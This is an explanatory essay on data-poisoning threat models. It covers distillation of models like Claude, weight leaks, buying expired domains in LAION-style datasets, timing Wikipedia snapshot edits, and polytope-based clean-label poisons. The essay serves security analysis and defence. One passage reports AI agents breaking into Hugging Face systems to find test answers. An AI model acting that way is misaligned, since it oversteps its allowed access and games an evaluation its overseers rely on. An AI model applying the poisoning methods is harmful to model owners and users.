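Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026, US companies accused competitors of distilling their models without permission. In February, Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack on its Gemini models that used 100,000 queries.

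MeriTalk reported that three US federal agencies made similar accusations in September 2026. The agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from US models since late 2024. China called the claims unfounded, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The figures come from the companies and agencies making the accusations.

A distiller collects a model's answers, which doesn't require a break-in or, as Financial Express explains, the original model's internal parameters. Press reports sometimes describe distillation as if someone had taken the model itself. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that, according to a White House memorandum, foreign groups were breaking into US networks to extract models, but the passage of the memorandum that Lawfare quotes is about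 distillation.

Anthropic has since made large-scale collection harder. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. If they work as described, they limit how closely a competitor can imitate the model. But even a full record of that text would not contain the features Claude computes internally.

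A student model trained on a teacher's outputs can give the same answers while computing different features. In the invented example, suppose that every ordinary input has x2 = 0. Then f and g give identical features for all of them, so a student that had learned g instead of f would pass any test on ordinary inputs. But the poison (0, 1) has feature 10 under one function and 2 under the other. Training on normal data does little to make the student copy the teacher's response to the faint patterns that a collision exploits. The student may also have a different architecture, with fewer layers or features.

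Real networks differ in this way too. In experiments by Chen, Shen and colleagues, 100-class models that used VGG16 usually gave different labels to images that collided in VGG19, though both networks belong to the same family. The researchers could also tell apart two versions of AlexNet that had the same architecture but different weights.

The evidence from language models is weaker. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. *TokenPrint* compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, as a stand-in for R1, and the results for these students did not clearly differ from those for other models by Chinese laboratories. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and one Llama-based student had shifted measurably from its starting model. *TokenPrint* also compared the tokens that models produce, not their internal features, which could differ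 even more.

The four-month gap between open and closed models is likewise a difference in capability. Two models with the same test scores may have different architectures, training data and random starting weights, so an attacker can't tell from the scores whether a collision in one will hold in the other. Distillation produces a substitute model, and its usefulness for poisoning depends on how well poisons made with it work on the original.

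### Leaks and theft

Someone with a copy of the weights file, and enough information about the architecture to run it, has everything about the model that an attacker can't get by querying or imitating it. Some weights have become public because a person with legitimate access passed them on. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA models in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of an older model. Mistral had built that model on Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were already public.

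Theft from a laboratory is harder to assess because there are few public cases to study. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security for laboratories. These estimates are judgements about what attackers could do, so they don't show how often anyone has stolen weights.

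The architecture may be easier to obtain than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same framework to the design knowledge behind AI systems and lists 44 ways to attack it. RAND considers this knowledge harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal part of it in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. For example, an employee who changes jobs can remember how many layers a network has, but not billions of weights. RAND also says that companies can greatly reduce the risk with practical measures. An attacker who learned only the architecture would have grey-box knowledge.

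Stolen weights can also go out of date. If the owner trains the next model from new random weights, the stolen weights are at best a good substitute for the new ones. An intruder who could copy the weights might also be able to access the training data directly, and would then have less need for poisons subtle enough to pass a human check.

### What attackers can realistically know about different victims

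An attacker's chances therefore depend mainly on how the owner built the model. The table assumes an attacker without inside help. The last column applies only if outsiders can query the model.

| Victim | Architecture | Weights | What queries can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public extractor, frozen | yes, once the attacker knows which network it is | the whole extractor, exactly as the victim will use it, but not the new last layer | the identity of the network, and possibly the current last layer |
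| Public model, fine-tuned | yes, once the attacker knows which model it is | the starting weights, which become less accurate as the owner trains | the identity of the starting model, less reliably after heavy fine-tuning |
| Private model trained from scratch | only if the owner has disclosed it | none | answers for training a substitute, or a near-exact copy if the network is very small and simple |
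| Closed frontier model | little or nothing | none | answers for training a substitute, and the number of features or the last layer if the API reveals enough about the scores |

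## Whether an attacker can learn and alter the training data

Even an attacker with an exact copy of the victim's feature extractor has to get poisons into the training set. The attacker doesn't need to read the rest of that set, but reading it helps them estimate where the new boundary will fall or train a substitute model.

For some public datasets, an attacker can both learn the training data and alter it, because anyone can see the list of web pages that a developer will download, and so work out which pages to alter. With private data, an outsider may be able to add examples without reading any of the others.

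### Public datasets and web crawls

Many large image datasets contain links to images instead of the images themselves. LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in 2022, lists five billion web addresses, each with a caption, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the listed sites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, attribute this format to the cost of storage and to worries about privacy and copyright. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the developers of the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have disclosed training them on parts of LAION-5B. An attacker who wanted to poison a later version of one of these generators could start from the same list.

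The list only approximates the training set, partly because developers train on selections from it. The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion used LAION-Aesthetics, a subset LAION chose using a model that scores how attractive images are. An attacker could run the same scoring model over the list, but would still not know what other filters a developer applied.

The pictures also change. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned images. When they downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Many site owners had presumably just resized or recompressed their pictures, so a later copy would still be good enough to train a substitute model, but less reliable for predicting exactly what the victim's model will learn.

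Developers of language models draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive containing petabytes of web pages. An attacker can read any page in it, but not the developer's rules for choosing which pages to keep. Companies have also become more reluctant to name their sources. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), this makes it hard to tell how much current image generators rely on LAION's lists.

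### What disclosure laws reveal

Two laws now require some developers to describe their training data. One is the European Union's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. The European Commission published a template for the required summary in July 2025. Developers must name the largest public datasets they used, give the amount of each kind of data in broad ranges, and list the top 10 per cent of web domains by volume of data scraped. Small companies may list a smaller share. Developers describe privately obtained data only in general terms. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, so some models in use in late 2026 may not have one yet.

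California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the data used to train generative AI. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the data includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material. The law doesn't require a ranked list of domains.

Neither law makes a developer publish the training examples themselves, and neither would normally apply to a company that makes a luggage scanner. The European summary may be more useful to an attacker for altering the training data than for learning what it contains. A listed domain that lets visitors post their own material is an obvious place to plant poisoned examples, and the template also has a field for whether the developer trained on users' interactions with its services. But a summary describes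 a model that already exists, so the attacker has to count on the developer collecting data from the same places next time.

### Recovering examples from a finished model

Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes attacks in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen certain captions from their training data and got back images almost identical to the originals. An attacker must already have the captions to do this, so the method is better for confirming that a developer used a known dataset than for discovering an unknown one.

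An attacker can query a language model to get training text they didn't already have. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised word for word. These passages are a tiny part of its training data, and an unrepresentative one, since models tend to memorise text that occurs many times.

In membership inference, an attacker who already holds an example uses the model's output to judge whether the owner trained on it. This could help the attacker choose between candidate datasets, but it can't produce an example the attacker doesn't have.

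There is some evidence that a model's output reveals the general subject of its training data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) studied models adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It inferred the subject area of the fine-tuning data from the text that the models wrote in reply to a fixed set of neutral prompts. The main test had only 36 training runs, and the chosen subjects were very different from one another. Inferring the subject from the weights instead of the text was not clearly more accurate than chance.

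In a pilot, the classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy, but a control test showed that it was recognising datasets it had already encountered rather than subjects. This suggests that an attacker with several candidate datasets, including the right one, may be able to confirm which is right. That is easier than reconstructing an unknown dataset.

All these methods examine a model that the owner has already trained, but the attacker has to put the poisons into the next training set. The methods are therefore most useful to the attacker if the owner keeps the old data and adds to it.

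### Buying addresses on a published list

Carlini and colleagues tested whether an ordinary outsider could poison web-scale datasets, which they say earlier researchers had mostly assumed was possible. Their first method, split-view poisoning, exploits the delay between a maintainer listing a web address and someone downloading from it.

Domain names are rented, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can take the name over. The attacker searches the published list for images on expired domains, buys some of those domains, and puts new images at the listed addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's images. The attacker can't change the captions, but can read them before buying. An attacker who needs poisons labelled "dog", for example, could pick domains whose images have "dog" in the caption.

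Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets in 2022 and worked out how much of each an attacker could take over for $1,000. The table gives five of them. The last column is calculated from their minimum shares.

| Dataset | Year | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Minimum share for $1,000 | Roughly how many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
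| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it for under $1,000, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in that time.

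The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering those for images with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They may have missed others, because they counted a download only if it came from a single internet address and requested at least 90 per cent of the images on their domains.

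They also tested whether such images would affect a model. They picked ten ordinary pictures and chose a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each picture, they took 1,000 images whose captions contained the wrong label, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and replaced them with copies of the picture in their own copy of LAION-400M. After training, the model gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter reject ten harmless pictures as indecent, and succeeded with nine.

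These results come from training one model, so the success rates are rough. The poisons were not clean-label, since anyone who saw the same unrelated picture under 1,000 captions about apples would notice something wrong. The attack relies on nobody checking the images, which is reasonable to assume for a list of 400 million images but not for a few thousand scans that a company labels by hand.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one domain had both changed hands and started serving different pictures, and its new owner was showing advertisements. Their check of LAION-400M was less thorough because about 183 million of its images, on more than 4 million domains, had changed by August 2022, and they could examine only a few thousand of those domains. A small attack could have gone unnoticed among so many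 harmless changes.

### Timing edits to a snapshot

Wikipedia is harder to poison in this way because volunteers usually reverse vandalism quickly. But developers train on complete copies of the site, not the live version. Wikipedia publishes these copies on a fixed schedule, and those of the English edition were made on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a false edit is present when the software copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this.

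The attacker has to predict when the software will reach a particular article. It works through articles in order of their identification numbers, at about the same pace each time, and Wikipedia publishes the start time. The estimate is

time of copying ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of copying last time − start of last snapshot).

If the last snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at ten past seven, the next one to start at midnight should reach it at about the same time. Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copied each article, but an attacker can estimate this fairly closely by checking which edits the last snapshot includes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could usually predict the time of copying to within about an hour. About 32 per cent of reversals on the English Wikipedia took more than an hour.

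An edit misses the snapshot if it is made after the article is copied, or so early that a volunteer reverts it first. Allowing for both, the researchers calculated that at least 6.5 per cent of well-timed edits would end up in the snapshot. They describe this as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but concede that rate limits and bans would prevent editing on that scale. The figure is more useful as an estimate of the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds. An attacker who targets only a few articles can try again after each reversal, and can choose articles that few people watch.

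The estimate is indirect because the researchers thought it would be unethical to make edits themselves. They instead used 18 months of edit records to infer how quickly edits are reversed. They repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one, with success rates as high as 25.3 per cent.

How much an edit matters depends on what else is in the training set. English Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but only 1.5 per cent of the Pile, a later and broader collection of text.

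### What the maintainers changed

The standard protection against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer records a hash for each image when compiling the list, and the downloader discards any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to include hashes, among them Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they had observed.

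A hash helps only if people check it. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Checking also discards harmless images, because an image that its owner has resized fails the check just as a poisoned one does. In 2023, requiring matching hashes for Conceptual Captions 3M would have discarded 1.8 million images that were still online and kept 1.1 million. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to many users preferring an accurate model to a secure one. Three more datasets were released without hashes after the first version of their paper appeared.

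For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5 per cent of articles from a randomly timed edit. They also proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before publishing it. They reported the problem to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, and the foundation's researchers acknowledged it.

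Conference reviewers objected that the split-view attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks. Their reply is correct for the datasets they measured, but an owner who checks hashes can stop this attack without keeping the model or the data secret.

Developers were still using the same format in 2025. CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, is also a list of addresses, and *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that anyone who downloads it scrapes the listed sites again. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and in August 2024 released a version without the links to that material. Such cleaning removes known bad links but doesn't stop the new owner of a listed domain from changing what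 appears at the remaining ones.

Hashes are also reliable only if nobody has tampered with the published list, which depends on the security of the site that hosts it. That site is often Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with public ones. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were OpenAI models looking for answers to a test they were taking. If so, they were trying to read data, not change it. Dubach cautions on a personal website that even if no unauthorised software package was released, the intruders may still have had write access.

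### How many poisons an image search lets in

Some owners build a smaller dataset by searching for pictures of each class. In an appendix to their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated how much of such a dataset one attacker could control. They searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names, such as "airplane" and "dog", and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source.

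The largest source supplied between 5 images (for frogs) and 14 (for dogs), with an average of about 8 across the ten classes. The five largest sources of dog images together supplied 36. An attacker who controlled the largest source for one class would therefore control 5 to 14 per cent of that class, but only 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of a dataset with ten equal classes. With 1,000 equal classes, even 10 per cent of one class would be 0.01 per cent of the dataset.

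Schwarzschild and colleagues used these counts to set the budget for their transfer-learning tests on CIFAR-10 at 25 poisons among 250 images of a class. They consider that large for a realistic attacker, and it is slightly more than the average top source would supply. But the case study covers only one search engine and ten common words. It also assumes that the attacker is limited to existing sources, when someone could set up several websites or try to push their own pictures up the rankings. On the other hand, a source that ranks well may be a large company's site that an outsider can't alter.

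They also warn against judging an attack by the share of data it needs, because poisoning the same share can work poorly in one dataset and well in another. When they kept the poisons at 1 per cent and increased the dataset from 500 images to 50,000, the success rate of feature collision rose from 46 to 78 per cent. One backdoor attack rose from 6 to 92 per cent, while an attack by Zhu and colleagues fell from 100 to 26 per cent.

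### What practitioners report

The best evidence that researchers exaggerate attackers' access is a survey reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). The survey was anonymous and ran from April to July 2023. It recruited people who work with AI in industry through social media, professional forums and personal contacts. In total, 271 people took part, and 201 answered every question. About half had models in production, and about three quarters worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America.

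The questionnaire had 43 questions, including whether third parties could access the training data or the model, submit inputs, or see outputs. Participants who worked on several projects answered for one of them. The shares below are of all participants, and the rest gave another answer or none.

| | No access | Outsiders have access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
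| Submitting inputs | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing outputs | 37% | 49.1% |

In the most common combination, at 32.8 per cent, outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs but had no access to the data or the model. Another 25.1 per cent allowed no access, and only 1.8 per cent allowed all four kinds of access. Where participants allowed queries, they tended to set either a very low limit or none, with about 16 per cent permitting fewer than 100 queries and about the same share permitting any number.

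These figures are strong evidence that a white-box attacker with the full training set is not typical. The evidence is even stronger for backdoor attackers, since only 4.7 per cent of participants gave outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs.

Grosse and colleagues also compared how much training data published attacks alter with how much an attacker might reach in practice. They took the published figures from an earlier literature survey, in which 13 of 16 papers on poisoning altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data and the other three altered more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 altered 10 to 30 per cent and 12 altered less. To gauge what an attacker might reach, they asked participants what share of their training data came from public sources. About 30 per cent of participants used no public data, and 20 per cent used some but less than a tenth. The researchers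 estimated that fewer than 11 per cent of participants got 10 to 30 per cent of their data from public sources, which is the share that most papers assume an attacker can alter. They concluded that research had concentrated on the rarest case in practice.

That conclusion depends on treating data "from public sources" as data an attacker can alter. This overstates the attacker's reach, because a company may take half its data from the web without any one attacker being able to alter all of that half. Judging by Carlini and colleagues' figures, a cheap attack would reach a small fraction of 1 per cent. The survey can also understate the attacker's reach, because it leaves out private data that outsiders send in.

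The finding that attackers can't alter 10 per cent of a training set is a much weaker objection to targeted attacks such as those of Shafahi et al. and Geiping et al., which need far less poisoned data. Grosse et al. use "poisoning" for attacks that lower accuracy in general, which usually need a lot of poisoned data, and they group targeted attacks with backdoors.

Even when participants reported "no access", an attacker may also be able to alter the websites that the data came from before it is copied. Among participants who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, 47.1 per cent used no public data, but at least 42 per cent took some of their data from public sources, and 10 per cent took more than three quarters. Similarly, only 7.7 per cent said that their model was public, but 48.1 per cent said that they fine-tuned models from third parties, some of which may be public.

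Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a survey of practitioners can record only the routes that practitioners know about. Someone who doesn't know that a domain in their dataset has changed hands will report that outsiders have no access. The researchers had also planned to analyse answers about how easily participants could spot an attack or judge the quality of their data, but those answers contained too little information. So the survey can't show how many poisons would get past companies' checks.

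The sample has other limits. It includes only English speakers, and the reported margin of error is about 6 percentage points, almost as large as a figure such as 6.6 per cent. Every participant counts equally, whether their model serves ten people or millions. A single attack on a widely used public model could affect many companies that each reported having closed systems. The answers describe 2023, before many companies had adopted large language models.

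### Private data that outsiders supply

The questionnaire distinguished access within the company from access by third parties, and it counted both clients and employees as within the company. A company that trains on its customers' files could therefore report that no third party had access to its training data, even though any customer could add to it. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that many practitioners build datasets from emails and files their systems receive, or from material that users post, and have no way to exclude malicious contributors.

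Email is the simplest case. The sender chooses the message but not the label, which comes from the recipients or the spam filter's owner. This suits a clean-label attacker, who wants the message labelled correctly. The retailer in Shafahi and colleagues' example could send obvious spam containing phrases typical of her competitor and rely on recipients to mark it as spam.

Security companies also train malware detectors on samples that people submit, and they decide for themselves which are harmful. An attacker could submit harmless programs that share unusual features with a planned piece of malware and hope that the company labels them safe. The attacker can't easily tell how many of these samples the company kept. If it trained on a million files and kept 100 of the attacker's, they would make up 0.01 per cent of the training data, the same share that $60 buys in LAION-400M.

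An attacker has more control when a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, because a user with several accounts can choose both the example (the conversation) and its label (the rating). The company can limit this by giving new accounts less weight, discarding near-duplicates or having staff check a sample. Outsiders usually don't know which of these it does, or whether it uses their ratings at all.

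In each of these cases the attacker can write to the data but can read only their own contributions. The route into the dataset also limits what a poison can look like. If the luggage-scanner company trains on scans from airports that use its machines, any passenger could add an example by checking in a bag. But a passenger can choose only what to pack, not the value of each pixel in the scan, so they can't introduce the faint pixel pattern that the feature-collision formula produces.

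## Building poisons on substitute models

An attacker who can add images to the training set but can't get the victim's extractor has to compute the poisons on one or more substitute models, which they usually train on data like the victim's. Transferability is how well these poisons then work on the victim's model.

### Colliding in several networks at once

Zhu and colleagues argue that a poison that collides with its target in one network may not do so in another, because the networks compute different features. If the features were the same, the same linear last layer would be best for both networks and they would be equally accurate, but in practice their accuracies differ. However, Tramèr and colleagues had found in 2017 that models trained on the same data share many weaknesses, and that one small change to an image can fool several of them. This gave Zhu and colleagues some hope of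 finding a poison that collides with the target in many networks, perhaps including the victim's.

The most direct way to look for one is to minimise the feature distance over several substitutes together. With m extractors f₁ to fₘ and k poisons p₁ to pₖ, the attacker minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖fᵢ(pⱼ) − fᵢ(t)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖².

The sum runs over every pairing of an extractor with a poison. Extractors produce lists of different lengths, with numbers of different sizes, so each distance is divided by the size of the target's features. Otherwise, the extractor with the largest numbers would dominate the sum.

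Requiring each poison to collide with the target under several substitute models is too restrictive. Under the invented extractors from earlier, f = x1 + 10·x2 and g = x1 + 2·x2, the target (10, 0) has feature 10. An attacker who only needs a collision under f can use (0, 1), which is close to the base example. A collision under both requires x1 + 10·x2 = 10 and x1 + 2·x2 = 10, and only the target itself satisfies both equations.

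Real images leave more room, but it is still limited. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and each network imposes hundreds or thousands of conditions, so a dozen or more networks can easily impose more conditions than there are pixel values. This makes the optimiser even more likely than with a single extractor to draw the target into the poison. When Zhu and colleagues used this method to make pictures of hooks collide with a picture of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another, which a human labeller would notice. Even a poison that collides with the target in every substitute may not do so in the victim's network, which was not among them.

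### Surrounding the target

Zhu and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that each poison match the target. In their convex polytope attack, the poisons only have to surround it. A convex polytope is the shape whose corners are a given set of points, such as a line segment for two points or a triangle for three. The attacker tries to place the poisons' features so that the target's features lie inside this shape, in every substitute:

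minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²

where, for each extractor i, the weights cᵢⱼ are at least 0 and add up to 1, and no pixel of a poison differs from its base example by more than a fixed limit ε. The inner sum is a weighted average of the poisons' features. Points inside the polytope are exactly the points that some weighted average can reach, so the expression is zero when the target is inside in every network. The weights can differ from one network to the next, which means that the target can be near one corner in one substitute and near another corner in the next.

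The reason for surrounding the target is a proposition that Zhu and colleagues prove. It states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons the label "safe" also gives the target the label "safe".
2. The target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The second condition implies the first. A linear classifier gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and it labels an input "safe" if the score for "safe" is higher than every other score. If "safe" has the highest score for each poison, it also has the highest score for any weighted average of the poisons, because averaging the features also averages the scores. The target is such an average, so the classifier labels it "safe" too.

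Conversely, suppose the target lies outside the polytope. Let u be the point of the polytope closest to the target, and draw a flat boundary halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. The whole polytope is on u's side, because if any of it crossed the boundary, the polytope would contain a point closer to the target than u. This boundary is a linear classifier that fits all the poisons and still classifies the target correctly, so the attacker has no guarantee.

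In one dimension, a linear classifier is a threshold. Suppose the target's feature is 10 and two poisons have features 8 and 12. Any threshold that leaves both poisons on the "safe" side also leaves the target there. Now suppose the victim uses a different extractor, which keeps the target at 10 but moves the poisons to 7 and 11. The target is still between them, so the attack still works. A single poison that matched the target at 10 but moved to 9 under the victim's extractor could fail, since a threshold at 9.5 would separate the two.

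The guarantee holds only if the target is inside the polytope in the victim's feature space, which the attacker can't check, and the victim's last layer fits all the poisons. Zhu and colleagues consider the second condition reasonable because accuracy on new images often keeps improving after a network fits its training data perfectly. They add that a target slightly outside the polytope can still get the wrong label. Here too the polytope has an advantage over a collision, because there is more space close to a polytope than close to a single point.

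To compute the poisons, the attackers alternate between finding the best weights for the current poisons and changing the poisons' pixels by one gradient step through all the networks. They also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of each network's units at every step. This forces the poisons to work on many slightly different versions of each substitute, without using extra memory.

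### Tests on known and unknown architectures

Zhu and colleagues tested both methods on victims who froze the feature extractor and trained only the last layer. The extractors had been trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. The victim trained the last layer on 500 other images, 50 from each class. The attacker altered five of the ship images, or 1 per cent of the set, to get a particular image of a frog classified as a ship. Zhu and colleagues repeated the test for 50 frog images.

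The attacker had 18 substitute models, three from each of six architectures. Six of the victim models used these architectures but started training from different random weights, so the attack on them was grey-box. Two more victims, a ResNet18 and a DenseNet121, had architectures not among the substitutes.

The collision attack built on all the substitutes succeeded at most 50 per cent of the time on any victim. The polytope attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time or more on most victims, and it hardly affected accuracy on other images.

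This is good evidence that an attack can succeed without access to the victim's weights, and sometimes without knowledge of its architecture. But the victims were easier to attack than many real ones. The researchers chose training settings that made the last layer overfit the 500 images, in line with their assumption about how owners behave. The substitutes had also been trained on the same 48,000 images as the victims' extractors.

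When the owner retrained every layer, the attack almost never worked at first. It failed completely on a ResNet50, even though the substitutes included that architecture, and did best on a ResNet18, which they did not include. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a more capable network can learn to tell the poisons from the target, because the poisons all come from one class and the target from another, and that the smaller ResNet18 is less able to do so.

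They remedied this by surrounding the target at several depths of each network as well as in the final features. A classifier that used only the early layers would be weaker than the full network, so it should be easier to mislead. Attacking at several depths also adds variety to the substitutes. With this change, the attack succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on all four victims whose architectures the attacker knew. It still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from those of the substitutes.

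### Moving the target to the centre

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) designed *Bullseye Polytope* to fix a weakness in the polytope objective. The objective falls to zero as soon as the target is inside the polytope, so optimisation can stop with the target only just inside. In one dimension, for example, poisons at 9.9 and 14 surround a target at 10, so the objective is zero. If the victim's extractor moved both poisons up by 0.2, the target would be outside.

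Their attack fixes every weight at 1/k, where k is the number of poisons:

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖².

The average of the poisons must now match the target, which puts the target at their centre. Poisons at 9.9 and 14 average 11.95, so the optimiser would keep moving them. Poisons at 8 and 12 average 10, which matches the target, and the extractor could shift both by almost 2 in either direction before the target no longer lay between them. This requirement is stricter than the polytope attack's but much looser than a collision's, since no single poison has to resemble the target.

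In the frozen-extractor test, this raised the success rate by 7 to 8 percentage points on average, provided the attacker averaged the poisons' features over several random draws of dropout at each step. When the owner retrained every layer, the gain was 18 points with one draw and 27 with three. The attack is also faster because it doesn't have to search for the weights. Computing five poisons with 18 substitutes took 47 minutes with a single draw. The original method took nearly 17 hours, about 15 of them on the search.

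To test whether centring caused the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights, ranging from nearly equal to very unequal. Success generally rose as the weights became more equal, especially on victim models with unknown architectures, so fixing the weights in advance doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

They also varied the attacker's budget, using a shorter version of the attack on frozen extractors:

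| Number of poisons among 500 images | Success rate, averaged over eight victims |
|---|---|
| 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 42.5% |
| 7 | 49.5% |
| 10 | 57.75% |

Larger changes to the pixels helped much less. Success rose from 4.5 to 40 per cent as the pixel limit increased from 0.01 to 0.05, but stayed at about 40 per cent even at a limit of 0.3. Most failures occurred because some of the victim's clean training images, which the attacker can't see, were so close to the target that the last layer kept the target in its true class, and often put some of the poisons there as well. An attacker can outnumber these images by adding more poisons, but not by making larger changes to the same five. An attacker who could read the victim's training set would know which targets to avoid.

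The choice of frogs and ships slightly favoured the attacker. The attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time for frogs and ships, compared with 41 per cent over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets per pair.

Aghakhani and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that the attacker knows the exact target image. They photographed cars from all sides, replaced fᵢ(t) with the average features of several views of one car, and tested the poisons on views they had not used. Using five views instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50 per cent, with the same number of poisons. An attacker who owned a suitcase could scan it from several angles, but he would need a scanner whose pictures resembled those from the victim's.

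### Whether the substitutes need the same training data

In the tests so far, the substitutes had trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. An outsider would more often have only a similar collection, so Zhu and colleagues varied the overlap. They trained 12 substitutes on the first 2,400 images of each class and compared three groups of victims. The first group had trained on 2,400 images per class, half of which the substitutes had also used. The second had trained on all 4,800 images per class. The researchers label both as 50 per cent overlap, although the second group had seen every image the substitutes used. The third group had trained only on the other 2,400 images per class, with no overlap.

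The polytope attack still worked on some victim models that shared no training data with the substitutes, including some whose architectures the attacker didn't know. It worked better on large networks such as DenseNet121 than on small ones such as MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because larger networks overfit more to their training images.

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the experiment with both attacks and 18 substitutes. With half the data shared, their method did up to 9 points better than the original. With none shared, the two attacks did about equally well, succeeding only 20 to 25 per cent of the time, much less than with half. With all the data shared, the polytope attack had succeeded about 50 per cent of the time or more against most victims. These figures aren't perfectly comparable because the networks in the overlap tests trained on half as many images, but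 the drop is large enough to suggest that access to the victim's data greatly helps an attacker who lacks the weights.

Even the "no overlap" condition is easier for the attacker than it sounds. Both halves came from CIFAR-10, so the same people had collected the pictures in the same way, shrunk them to the same size and sorted them into the same ten classes. An attacker who had to gather their own pictures of frogs and ships might do worse.

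### Looking ahead in training

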